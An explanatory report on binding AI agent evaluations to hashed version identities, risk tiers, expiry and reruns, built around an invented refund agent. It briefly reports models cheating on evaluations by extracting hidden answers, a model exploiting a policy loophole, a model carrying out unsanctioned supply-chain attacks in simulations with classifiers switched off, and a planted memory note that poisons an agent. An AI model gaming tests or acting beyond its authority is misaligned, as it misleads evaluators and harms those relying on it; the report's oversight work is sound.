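# Tying AI agent evaluations to versions and risk tiers, with expiry, reruns and canary rollout

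## What an evaluation of an AI agent shows, and about which system

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, instructions and tools that let it take actions, such as editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. The model itself only produces output, usually text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that output into actions. The harness gives the model a description of the situation and a list of tools, carries out any tool call in the reply, adds the result to the description, and repeats these steps until the task ends. It also enforces limits, for instance by blocking payments above a certain amount.

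Developers usually test an agent before releasing it to work on real requests. An evaluation is such a test, made up of a set of tasks, an environment in which the agent can act, and a method of scoring what it did. Inferring how an agent will behave in use from how it behaved in the test is only as reliable as the match between the agent tested and the agent released. This report therefore uses "version" to mean the whole configuration in use at a given time (model, harness, instructions, tools and permissions), not just the model's name.

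In an invented example, an online shop's refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day and may pay up to $500 on each without human approval. Before release, the shop ran the agent through 1,000 test cases, and it made no unauthorised refunds, meaning refunds that the shop's policy does not allow. How good this result is depends on several things that the score leaves out.

### How an agent changes while its model stays the same

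Suppose the shop keeps the same model for a year, but a manager rewrites the instructions to make the agent be more lenient with loyal customers, an engineer adds a tool for issuing store credit, and an update to the harness reduces how much of a long conversation the model receives. Any of these changes could alter which refunds the agent pays, even though the model's name stays the same.

Such effects can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games on which the ARC Prize Foundation tests models, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning-effort setting. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long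 conversations, it scored 98.6% at the same setting and 99.9% at a lower one. The harness and the reasoning effort also interact, so a developer who had measured the effect of reasoning effort in one harness would have learned very little about its effect in the other. Across effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

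OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of dropping them, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in harnesses that show its models at their best, while ARC Prize has a decent reason to use a plain one, since a shared interface makes different companies' models comparable. Neither harness gives the right number for the shop, because its customers will deal with an agent in the shop's own harness.

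Both results measure skill at puzzle games, not how often an agent oversteps its authority. But they suggest that a harness that handicaps the model can cause a safety test to miss a dangerous ability that the same model would show in a better harness.

Some changes happen without the shop doing anything. Many companies use a model over the internet through a provider. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a shared format for evaluation results, points out that the same model can give different outputs depending on the provider or the settings of the software that runs it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing agents, warns that the model name a user requests may not refer to a fixed underlying model. Its tool therefore logs both the name requested and the name the provider reports.

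### From a passed test to a release

Written out in full, the argument from the refund agent's clean score to its release has four premises:

1. The result describes the configuration that the shop tested.
2. The agent that the shop deploys is the same in every respect that matters.
3. The conditions of use still resemble those of the test.
4. The test was strict enough for the harm the agent could do.

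If all four hold, the result supports the release. People rarely state them, and each can fail while the others hold.

A faulty test can produce a score that doesn't reflect the tested configuration. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), a position paper on how testing should change as models become agents, describes several such faults. Files or cached data left over from one trial can make later trials fail together or help the agent pass them. In the shop example, if the test database still held the refund from the previous test case, the agent might refuse the next refund as a duplicate and pass for the wrong reason. A server can also silently cut off the end of a long prompt, so the model fails a question it never saw. The paper recommends a clean environment for every trial and a scorer that checks what happened, such as whether money left the account,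 instead of relying on the agent's message about it.

An agent's result also depends on the scoring method. In one reported flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy, which broke the constraints of the test but solved the user's problem. If a refund agent exploited a similar loophole, one scorer might rate its action helpful and another might rate it unauthorised. A score alone is therefore not enough, so an evaluation record stores the result with the version tested, the test conditions, the scoring method, the date and the use it supports.

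It is harder to establish that the deployed agent is the same as the tested one, because the two always differ in some respect. For example, the test probably used a mock payment system. The premise holds if no difference is material, where a material difference is one that could alter the behaviour the evaluation measured. A new paragraph in the instructions might be material, but a new colour for the chat window presumably isn't. To check for material differences, the shop can compare what it runs with a version record, which lists the parts of the tested configuration exactly. Rerun triggers help keep the premise true after release. They are events, fixed in advance, that oblige the shop to repeat some or all of the tests.

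Conditions of use can also change while the agent stays the same. Customers may learn from one another which stories get a refund, or the shop may start selling event tickets, which lead to different refund disputes than shoes do. Comparing configurations would not catch either change. Expiry protects the premise about conditions of use by limiting how long the shop may rely on the record. When this period, called the validity window, ends, the shop may no longer rely on the record, even if nobody has noticed a change.

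El Filali and Bedar distinguish risk assessment from evaluation, which people often confuse. Risk assessment identifies what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what the organisation finds unacceptable. Evaluation measures whether the failures happen, how often and under which conditions. A test result alone cannot show whether the test was strict enough, because that standard has to come from the risk assessment. Risk tiers help ensure that tests are strict enough. They sort deployments into classes according to what the agent may do, how independently and with what consequences, and fix how much evidence each class requires.

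A canary rollout is a partial, time-limited release that the developer watches before extending it. It limits the damage if one of the argument's premises turns out to be false. If the shop first sends the new agent 100 of its 10,000 daily requests, a false premise can affect only those 100 requests a day.

### What no failures in 1,000 cases can rule out

The strictness of the refund agent's test is something one can calculate. Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes an unauthorised refund on a single request. Assume that the test cases are independent of one another and come from the same mix as real requests. The agent then gets through *n* cases without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

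(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and from the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 cases the exact bound is 0.299%, and the rule gives 0.3%. At 10,000 requests a day, a 0.3% bound allows up to 30 unauthorised refunds a day, or $15,000 if each is for the $500 limit.

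This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. But an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, which would make about ten unauthorised refunds a day, still has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent cases without a failure. To lower the bound to one unauthorised refund a day, the shop would need 30,000 cases without a failure.

Both assumptions may also be wrong. Test writers often build many cases from a few templates. If the shop's 1,000 cases were 100 situations in ten wordings each, and the wordings of a situation always succeeded or failed together, the shop would have only 100 independent cases. The bound would rise to 3%, or 300 refunds a day. The mix of real requests may also differ from the test's, because people who want money they are not owed choose their requests with care, and the calculation does not cover kinds of request that the test did not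 contain.

El Filali and Bedar distinguish the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds from the chance that all *k* succeed. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 34.3% chance of three successes in a row. They regard the second figure as the one that counts for an agent that works without supervision. The refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day, so to have a 95% chance of a day with no unauthorised refunds, it could fail on only about one request in 195,000. A shop may well not need that, and may prefer to write off a few wrong refunds. A hospital whose agent changed prescriptions would judge the same error rate differently, so the required evidence has to depend on the use.

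### What evaluation reports record

Checking the four premises from outside requires a fairly full description of the test and the agent tested, which published results seldom include. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a common format for evaluation reports and applied it to 101,955 public results on 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of a few fields that a second tester would need to repeat the run, such as the cap on output length. For agent benchmarks, the fields for the evaluation's plan and its limits were always empty. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both developers and outsiders, the developers' reports filled in, on average, none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' reports filled in 16.6%. These figures cover public benchmark scores, and a company may keep much better records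 of the internal tests on which it bases a release.

The longer checklist behind the format draws on a review of 52 papers. Its items include the configuration evaluators actually ran, the model and tool versions, and any differences between the evaluated and deployed systems, which is close to the information needed to check the tested agent against the deployed one. Another item is "re-evaluation criteria (if any exist)", with triggers set in advance, such as a shift in performance, test material leaking into training data, or a change to the model or system. These triggers are reasons to reconsider the evaluation, for instance because a benchmark has become too easy to measure anything, but they do not make an approval to deploy an agent lapse. The format has an optional field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained or something newer has replaced it, but no developer in the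 whole collection had filled it in. Reuel and colleagues left the young literature on agent testing out of their review, though they expect most of their recommendations to apply there too.

Proposals for agent evaluations ask for more detail about the harness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, lists six things that every agent evaluation should report: the exact model, the harness, the environment, the outcomes (with attempted, completed and rule-abiding ones reported separately), repeated trials with their costs and failures, and the logs of the agent's actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) would require entries for the exact harness release, the model paired with it, the tools and the boundaries of the agent's workspace. Neither the survey's six items nor the minimal required fields of *Every Eval Ever* include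 a point at which retesting is required.

Two of the proposals connect the record to a release decision. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes a package of evaluation materials that a gatekeeper could use to decide whether to promote a model update or roll it back to the previous version. Its "version locking" item, though, fixes only the versions of the environment and the task set, so the agent has to be described elsewhere. El Filali and Bedar outline a process that starts with a risk assessment, turns the risks into measurable requirements, tests these in repeated runs with a fixed model, prompt and tools, and ends in a decision to deploy, block, restrict or roll back. They insist that evaluation must be continuous and that old tests should stay in use to catch regressions, but they give no date or event after which an earlier decision to deploy stops being valid.

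## Identifying the exact version that was tested

An approval can lapse when an agent changes only if someone can tell that it has changed, and names are a poor guide. In the invented shop, staff call the agent "the refund agent", a name that will probably stay the same even after every part has been replaced. The provider's name for the underlying model covers only one component. The engineers call the current release 3.2, but they set that number by hand, so if one of them edits the instructions and forgets to raise it, the shop has two different agents called 3.2.

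A version identity avoids this problem because software computes it from the configuration. If any listed component changes, the identity changes, even if no one announced the change.

Published model scores rarely identify the exact version tested. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited twelve checkpoints (saved states of a model) from four open-source release lines. It objects that model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their models, quote trust scores without a measurement date, and that the same score routinely carries over from one checkpoint to the next. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports a similar gap for models that customers reach over the internet. It reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies and found no case in which an outsider could trace a published safety evaluation all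 the way to the version being served. Some of these companies may give paying customers more detail, which the review would not have captured.

### What belongs to one deployment

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for agents at banks and similar firms. Each Agent Reliability Profile covers one deployed agent. It states the limits within which the agent works reliably, including its autonomy tier, and gives the evidence for that claim, how long the claim holds and which changes void it. Three of the six authors are at MLCommons, the non-profit that sponsors the proposal. One of them, Mike Hsu, is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator of US national banks. The others are at Zendesk, the Wharton School and the University of Edinburgh. The paper is a working draft, circulated for comment in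 September 2026, and describes compiling Profiles for real deployments as the next step.

Every Profile attaches to a "deployment identity", which contains at least:

- the model and its version
- the harness and its policy configuration
- the tool catalogue, including the catalogues of any servers that supply tools through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools)
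- the agent's credentials and roles
- the operating environment, including where the model runs
- the accountable owner
- the time at which this configuration was in force

If several agents work together, the identity also covers how they communicate, who may delegate what to whom, and how credentials pass between them.

The list covers more than a software engineer would usually count as part of a version. A new owner changes the deployment identity even if the agent behaves exactly as before, because a Profile also has to show who is responsible for the agent. But the list has no separate entry for the agent's instructions, which presumably fall under the harness's policy configuration, and it doesn't mention memory. For the refund agent, a shop would do well to list instructions and memory separately, since either could change which refunds the agent pays.

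### From a list of components to one identifier

The draft requires hashes and signatures but leaves open how to combine them. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string has 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces an entirely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The shop could use it as follows:

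1. It lists the components of the agent, such as the model, the instructions, the tool descriptions, the harness and the permissions.
2. It writes each component in a fixed format and hashes it together with its kind and name. Without a fixed format, the same settings saved in a different order would give a different hash.
3. It sorts the component hashes, joins them and hashes the result. This last hash is the identifier.
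4. It puts the identifier in the evaluation record and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.
5. Whenever the agent starts, a separate program recomputes the identifier from the files it is about to load and looks for a signed record with the same identifier. If it finds none, it does not start the agent.

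In symbols, if H is the hash function and the agent has *n* components, then

*h*ᵢ = H(kindᵢ, nameᵢ, contentᵢ) and *R* = H(sort(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ)),

where *R* is the identifier. The program in the last step has to run outside the agent's reach. Otherwise an agent with permission to edit files could change its own instructions and the check along with them.

The shop also has to decide what to leave out of *R*. The scoring software is not part of the agent, so it belongs in the record but not in the identifier. The time at which a configuration was in force should also be left out, because it would make every restart look like a new version. It is harder to decide how much of the environment to include. Hsu and colleagues reasonably regard an agent in a sandbox with read-only credentials as a different risk from the same product with production credentials, but if the shop hashed its mock payment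 system into *R*, the live agent could never match the tested one. One solution is to hash only the parts that should be identical in both places and list the known differences next to the result. The draft has a similar requirement, that each result include a statement of how closely the test setting matched the real deployment.

Suppose an engineer shortens the refund tool's description from "Pay a refund once the warehouse has confirmed the return" to "Pay a refund to the customer". The model uses these descriptions to decide which tool to call, so the agent may start paying refunds before the goods come back. The hashes in the table are invented and cut to four characters.

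| Component | When tested | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and release reported by the provider | 91af | 91af |
| Instructions | 3d70 | 3d70 |
| Tool descriptions | b2c4 | 07e9 |
| Harness | e615 | e615 |
| Permissions, including the $500 limit | 48bd | 48bd |
| **Identifier of the whole agent** | **5e0b** | **c81d** |

The 1,000 clean test cases were run on version 5e0b. The edited version, c81d, has no signed record, so it does not start, even though its model, product name and release number are unchanged. The component hashes show the shop which component changed, but not whether the edit matters, because correcting a spelling mistake would have changed the identifier just as much. The signature shows who vouched for the record, but it doesn't show that the test was well designed.

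### Dependencies that load later

A check at start-up misses whatever the agent loads afterwards. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for skills, which are folders of instructions and files that an agent loads when a task calls for them. In the paper's example, a user allows version 1.3 of a skill called invoice-pay to make one payment to a vendor. The skill relies on a helper, bank-wire 2.1, but does not require that specific version. When version 2.2 is released, the skill starts using it. The new helper contacts an analytics service and changes the recipient before the payment is sent. Nothing in the skill's own folder has changed, and the skill's signature is still valid.

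Their system, ClosureBound, builds a graph of a skill's direct and indirect dependencies. The nodes are instructions, files, packages, other skills, tools, models, services and descriptions of permitted effects, and each link between them has a type, such as "imports", "invokes" or "reads". ClosureBound hashes every node and link, then combines the hashes into one root hash. Including the links distinguishes a skill that uses a risky package directly from one that uses it only through a sandboxed helper, even though a plain list of parts would be the same for both.

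A permission then names one root, a limit on what the action may do, and a period in which it may happen. ClosureBound checks all this when the agent prepares the action, and resolves the whole graph again immediately before the action takes effect. If the root has changed, the action cannot happen without a new permission.

Zhu and Wang call the refusal to carry a permission over "version non-inheritance". They argue that the user approved the payment as carried out by particular software. If the permission passed automatically to the next release, whoever published the helper could decide what the user had agreed to. The formal proof is that any change to a relevant part changes the root (unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash), and the monitor accepts only the root named in the permission. But it assumes that the graph contains every part that could affect the action.

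This assumption is hard to meet in practice. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills from repositories run by Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 526 that came with extra files, only 21 named all of those files in their main instruction file, and 67 of the 549 had links that led outside their own folder. These counts suggest that reading the main file is a bad way to find a skill's dependencies. They don't measure how many dependencies a good tool would miss, because a skill can load a file without naming it in full.

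Every helper update interrupts the agent until someone approves it, which is inconvenient. ClosureBound reduces the work of approval by listing exactly what changed, and a user may approve a range of versions in advance if the range is part of the permission. An instruction to use the latest version doesn't count as a range, because nobody can know what that version will include.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 40 constructed cases, 32 of which involved an unsafe action. A monitor that checked only the skill's own folder let 26 of the unsafe actions through. Checking all dependencies once, at loading, let 20 through. Checking both the dependencies and the intended action during preparation, without repeating the check at the end, let 8 through. The full design stopped all 32 and handled the 8 harmless cases correctly. Because the same people wrote the cases and the monitor, and have not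 released the implementation, these results are evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but very weak evidence of how it would fare against real attackers. Comparing the weaker monitors is more informative because it shows which gap each added check closes.

### A readable inventory

A reviewer can't tell from a changed hash what the agent can now do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an inventory that would show this. Software companies already keep bills of materials, which list the packages in each product and help them, for example, find every product that contains a faulty package. AgentRiskBOM adds what an agent may do with its parts. It has fields for hashes of the prompts, the source and side effects of each tool, the type of memory and how long it lasts, the scope of credentials, the actions that need human approval, and the logs that investigators would need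 after an incident.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the inventory for 13 open-source agents and then made 33 changes to the entries, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their comparison program found all 33 and classified each correctly. This was an easy test, because the changes were edits to the inventory itself, in fields the program was built to compare. If an engineer gives an agent a new credential and doesn't update the inventory, the program can't detect the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

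ClosureBound and AgentRiskBOM also handle missing information differently. AgentRiskBOM lets a company mark a field as unknown, because few companies would adopt a format that forced them to disclose everything. ClosureBound blocks action when a relevant dependency is unknown. The lenient rule seems right for an inventory of all the agents in a company, since an incomplete entry is better than none. The strict rule is safer for an agent that is about to send money. The refund agent could use both, with a hash check to determine whether it may start and an inventory to help a reviewer understand what changed.

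### Harness, scoring and safeguards

GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores also show that comparisons can mislead when a score is reported without its harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score, 99.9%, without naming the harness in that sentence. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports then compared this figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like gain was about 55 percentage points instead of 92, which is still very large. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with the harness labelled. It also ran Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own code, and describes those results as the combined performance of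 the model and its tools.

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules for such attempts:

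| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

So the estimate varies by a factor of more than 20 for the same model and runs. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also thinks the harness prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

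METR's post also shows that a precise-looking model name can refer to more than one system. OpenAI gave METR access to both the final checkpoint of Sol and a version described as "railfree", presumably one with some safeguards removed. METR reports the time horizons for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without saying which version produced them.

The record should state which safeguards were active, because evaluators often switch them off on purpose. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to TNW's news report, the tests used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. In an earlier exercise with seven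 other models, AISI also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure what the models can really do, and noted that developers usually deploy their models with such filters.

A test without classifiers helps show what could happen if someone got around them, but not how often customers will see the behaviour. Testing with classifiers gives a closer estimate of that rate, but can hide a dangerous tendency in the model. OpenAI describes its protection as layers of refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it and later detection of misuse, and it added new classifiers for GPT-5.6. Because a company can change the classifiers without changing the model, the record needs to state which classifiers were running and their versions.

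### When the provider changes the model

The model row in the refund agent's table of hashes won't reveal every change to the model, because the shop uses a hosted model and can hash only the name and release that the provider reports. The identifier would stay at 5e0b even if the provider switched to a compressed or further-trained copy. If the shop ran an open model on its own machines, it could hash the model file.

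Many providers offer pinned model names, which suggest that the model behind each name will not change. Chauvin et al. (2026), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, report that customers rely on this consistency but hardly anyone checks it, because existing audits cost too much to run regularly. Their method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), which some providers return as logarithms on request. Because these values usually fluctuate even when the model has not changed, the auditor asks for a single token of output, averages each token's log probability across repeated requests, and tests statistically whether the averages differ from earlier ones. Chauvin et al. report that the test can detect a single step of additional training, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods.

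This shows that customers can detect small changes where a provider returns log probabilities, but not how often providers make them. The method may also be too sensitive for the shop's purposes, since one step of extra training would probably not affect any refunds. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper addressed to a large machine-learning conference, proposes a coarser check in which researchers publish a small set of probes along with their results. The probes test things that should stay constant, such as answer format, tool choice or the refusal of a forbidden request.

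The shop could combine a daily log-probability test, which would tell it that the model had probably changed, with a few dozen fixed refund requests, which would give it a first impression of whether the change affected refunds. Neither is as good as a hash of the model file, so the record should say that the provider reported the version and when the shop last checked it, instead of presenting the version as measured. The Agent Reliability Profile allows for this distinction by requiring every important field to show whether its content was measured, taken from the configuration, taken from a document, vouched for by a named owner or missing.

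### Memory, remote tools and retired models

Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on customers, such as "has returned three pairs of boots since June". At 10,000 requests a day, the notes change constantly. If the shop included them in the identifier, it would have a new version every few seconds, none with a valid test result. If it left memory out entirely, the record would omit an important influence on the agent. ClosureBound's definition doesn't resolve this problem, because it counts as relevant anything that can alter an action's recipient or arguments, and a customer note can alter both.

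A workable compromise is to hash the memory's rules and treat its contents as part of the test conditions. The rules cover who may write a note, how long it lasts and how the agent finds it again. The shop would run the tests with several saved sets of notes, including an empty set, a typical one, and one in which a dishonest customer has planted a note that all her refunds are pre-approved. It would store a hash of each set in the evaluation record. Notes unlike any of the tested ones could still change the agent's behaviour without changing its identifier, and only monitoring the agent in use could reveal that.

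Remote tools have the same weakness as remote models. Zhu and Wang distinguish between a service's address, its published description of what it accepts and returns, and the software that runs behind it. Many services let the customer verify only the address and the description. If the refund agent consults an outside fraud-scoring service, the shop can detect an added or removed field by hashing the service's description, but it can't detect that the service has started giving the same customers lower fraud scores.

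The July 2026 revision of MCP helps a little. Under it, servers return lists of tools in a consistent form, which makes them easier to hash, and can state how long a customer may keep a stored copy. Zhu and Wang warn that this period is not a promise that the service will stay the same. They suggest requiring stronger evidence for riskier actions. A service's address and description may be enough for looking up documentation, but for a payment they would want proof of which software is running, a tightly limited transaction agreed with the service, or a person's confirmation.

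A provider can also retire a pinned model. The refund agent's evaluation record is still accurate, but it describes a system that nobody can run any more. Under version non-inheritance, the successor starts with no approval, even if the provider recommends it as a direct replacement. After the retirement date, the shop can't run both models on the same requests to compare them, or roll back to the old model if the successor causes problems. It therefore needs to test the successor while the old model is still available, and to save the old model's complete test logs, because hashes of the logs can't be used for a comparison. A shop that ran an open model itself would not face this deadline.

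### Platforms that create agents by the thousand

All of this assumes that a company knows which agents it has. Hsu and colleagues note that BNY, a large US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. The payments company Stripe has a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams continuously create and modify their own agents. On such platforms, an agent's tools may depend on the session, so there is no fixed list of tools to hash before the agent starts. A separate record for each agent would also miss shared faults. If a credentials template grants too much access, every agent built from it has the fault, but their individual records may not show it.

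Hsu and colleagues propose that the platform carry a record of its own, the Platform Baseline Profile. It sets a ceiling that applies to every session: no agent exceeds a stated level of autonomy without passing a stated check, forbidden kinds of action are unavailable in the software, and no session can reach data outside its authorised context. To qualify, a platform needs six properties:

- software that enforces the ceiling on autonomy
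- a closed registry of skills and tools, with versions and rules for admission
- an unalterable record of what each session was actually able to do
- technical separation of data between contexts
- version control over the technical components of the profile
- a map of which agents depend on which components, so that updating one skill affects only the records that rely on it

Each agent on the platform still has a Profile, but it refers to the platform's record and version instead of repeating the platform's controls. The platform already stores the agent's configuration, so software can generate most of a basic Profile. The scheme is affordable at this scale because an independent assessor could examine the platform once, and the company could then individually test only its riskier agents.

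The ceiling covers only containment. If the shop built the refund agent on such a platform, a Baseline Profile could support the claim that no agent there can pay more than $500 without approval. It wouldn't show that the agent pays the right customers, so the shop would still need its 1,000 test cases. The scheme also concentrates risk, because a single session that breaks the ceiling disproves the platform's claim and voids the Profile of every agent that relies on it. Hsu and colleagues say there is no settled method yet for attacking thousands of agents to find such a session. They also leave open whether investigators can reliably tell from session records which permissions and safeguards were in force. Until that is established, an investigator may be unable to determine which version of a platform agent made a bad payment.

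## Matching the evidence to the level of risk

An agent's risk tier sets how much evidence its deployment needs. A version identifier can show that the deployed refund agent is the one that passed 1,000 test cases, but whether 1,000 cases were enough depends on the agent's tier.

An agent's risk depends on three things that vary separately: what the model can do, what the agent is permitted to do, and how harmful a mistake would be. Discussions of risk often treat them as one. The shop could use a model with advanced hacking skills to sort product reviews. A much weaker model could do more damage if the shop let it issue refunds without a limit. Permission to send email carries little risk when the agent is confirming a delivery, but serious risk when it is telling a patient to change a dose.

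### Why a result does not carry over to a higher tier

Suppose the shop had started more cautiously, with staff checking the day's refunds every evening before the bank sent the money. If they caught 90% of unauthorised refunds, the 1,000 clean cases would be consistent with at most 3 wrong payments a day instead of 30. If the shop then dropped the check, the agent's identifier would stay the same because none of its files had changed, and its evaluation record would still be accurate. But if the shop accepts up to five wrong payments a day, 1,000 clean cases would no longer be enough, and it would need about 6,000.

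It would also need different tests. When the evening check was the last safeguard, the shop needed evidence that its staff catch errors. Without that check, the shop relies on software as the last safeguard, so it needs to know what the agent does when a return record is missing or the payment service fails halfway through. The original 1,000 cases may have included neither.

### Four axes and twelve kinds of action

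Hsu and colleagues describe each deployment in their Agent Reliability Profile along four axes. The autonomy tier is how much the agent does on its own. The operational design domain, a term from automated driving, is the setting in which the agent is meant to work, including the task, the data, the customers and the cost of failure. The action classes are the kinds of action it may and may not take. The control envelope is the set of safeguards around it, such as spending caps, approval steps and logs. In symbols, the scope of a deployment *D* is

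*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*),

where *T* is the autonomy tier, *O* the domain, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ the permitted and prohibited action classes, and *C* the control envelope. A Profile claims that the agent works reliably within this scope and claims nothing about its behaviour outside it. Evidence can refute each part of the claim. For example, the claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow something outside *A*⁺, and the claim about controls fails if a documented safeguard is missing from the running system.

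The autonomy tiers differ in what the agent does and in who or what takes over when it can't continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | None needed |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one at a time | The person |
| T2 | Works through several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, continuously |
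| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set triggers | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval, while software blocks anything outside them | The system, which moves to a tested safe state |
| U | Has unspecified limits, fallback or permitted actions | Undefined |

The refund agent can pay up to $500 without human approval, and the harness blocks larger payments. It therefore fits T4, provided the shop has defined and tested what happens when the agent gets stuck. Otherwise its status is U, for "unprofiled", and the shop must fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

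The twelve action classes run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Class | Action | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Read; analyse | Nothing to undo |
| A3, A4 | Draft for a person; recommend or route | Fully |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Yes |
| A6 | Commit internally, such as closing a case | Partly |
| A7 | Communicate with outsiders | With difficulty |
| A8 | Make a bounded transaction, such as blocking a card | Partly |
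| A9 | Move funds | No |
| A10 | File a report with a regulator | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 | Change access rights or infrastructure | No, and it creates further risk |
| A12 | Create other agents or give them credentials | It extends what the agent can do |

The refund agent's permitted set would contain A1, A2, A5, A7 and A9. The classes don't depend on the size of an action, so a $5 refund and a $5 million transfer are both A9, and only the cap in the control envelope distinguishes them. A reader who saw the action class without the other axes would therefore learn little about the shop's risk.

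### Levels of assurance and the weakest axis

Hsu and colleagues rate the evidence separately from the deployment. At Level 1, the company compiles its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result, but nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, the company tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests. A separate label marks agents that an assessor has also run in a shared environment. The shared environment allows comparison between companies, but the label doesn't raise the level because that environment differs from the one where the agent works.

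Each axis gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. In the invented shop, the evidence might look like this:

| Axis | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | In-house tests of what the agent does when it gets stuck | 2 |
| Operational design domain | The 1,000 in-house test cases | 2 |
| Action classes | An outside firm's attempts to make the agent take prohibited actions | 3 |
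| Control envelope | A settings file that lists the $500 cap, which nobody has tested | 1 |

*L* = min{2, 2, 3, 1} = 1

The average would be 2, which would make the agent look tested throughout even though nobody has checked the one control that keeps each mistake below $500. The shop can also use the rule to decide where to spend its money. Hiring the outside firm to examine the autonomy tier as well would leave the headline at 1. Testing the cap properly, for instance with a refund of $500.01 and two refunds of $400 on one order, could raise the headline to 2 within an afternoon.

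The levels depend on how the company obtained the evidence and who produced it, not on how much there is. A test of 1,000 clean cases and one of 30,000 could both qualify as Level 2. Hsu and colleagues suggest Level 3 for riskier agents, but they leave the company or its regulator to decide which level each kind of deployment requires. They list the link between risk and assurance as an open question.

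The Profile provides most of the terms for risk tiers, but the shop has to write the requirement itself. It might require an agent that moves money without approval to have at least Level 2 on every axis and enough clean cases to rule out more than five wrong payments a day, and the refund agent would meet neither condition.

### Two other scales

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent technical report on agents in large companies, defines five readiness levels. A Level 0 agent stays in a sandbox. A Level 1 agent retrieves and summarises information, a Level 2 agent prepares actions for a person to approve, and a Level 3 agent takes limited actions within the authority it has been given. A Level 4 agent carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with evidence that lets investigators replay its decisions. Sure advises most companies to begin with Levels 1 and 2.

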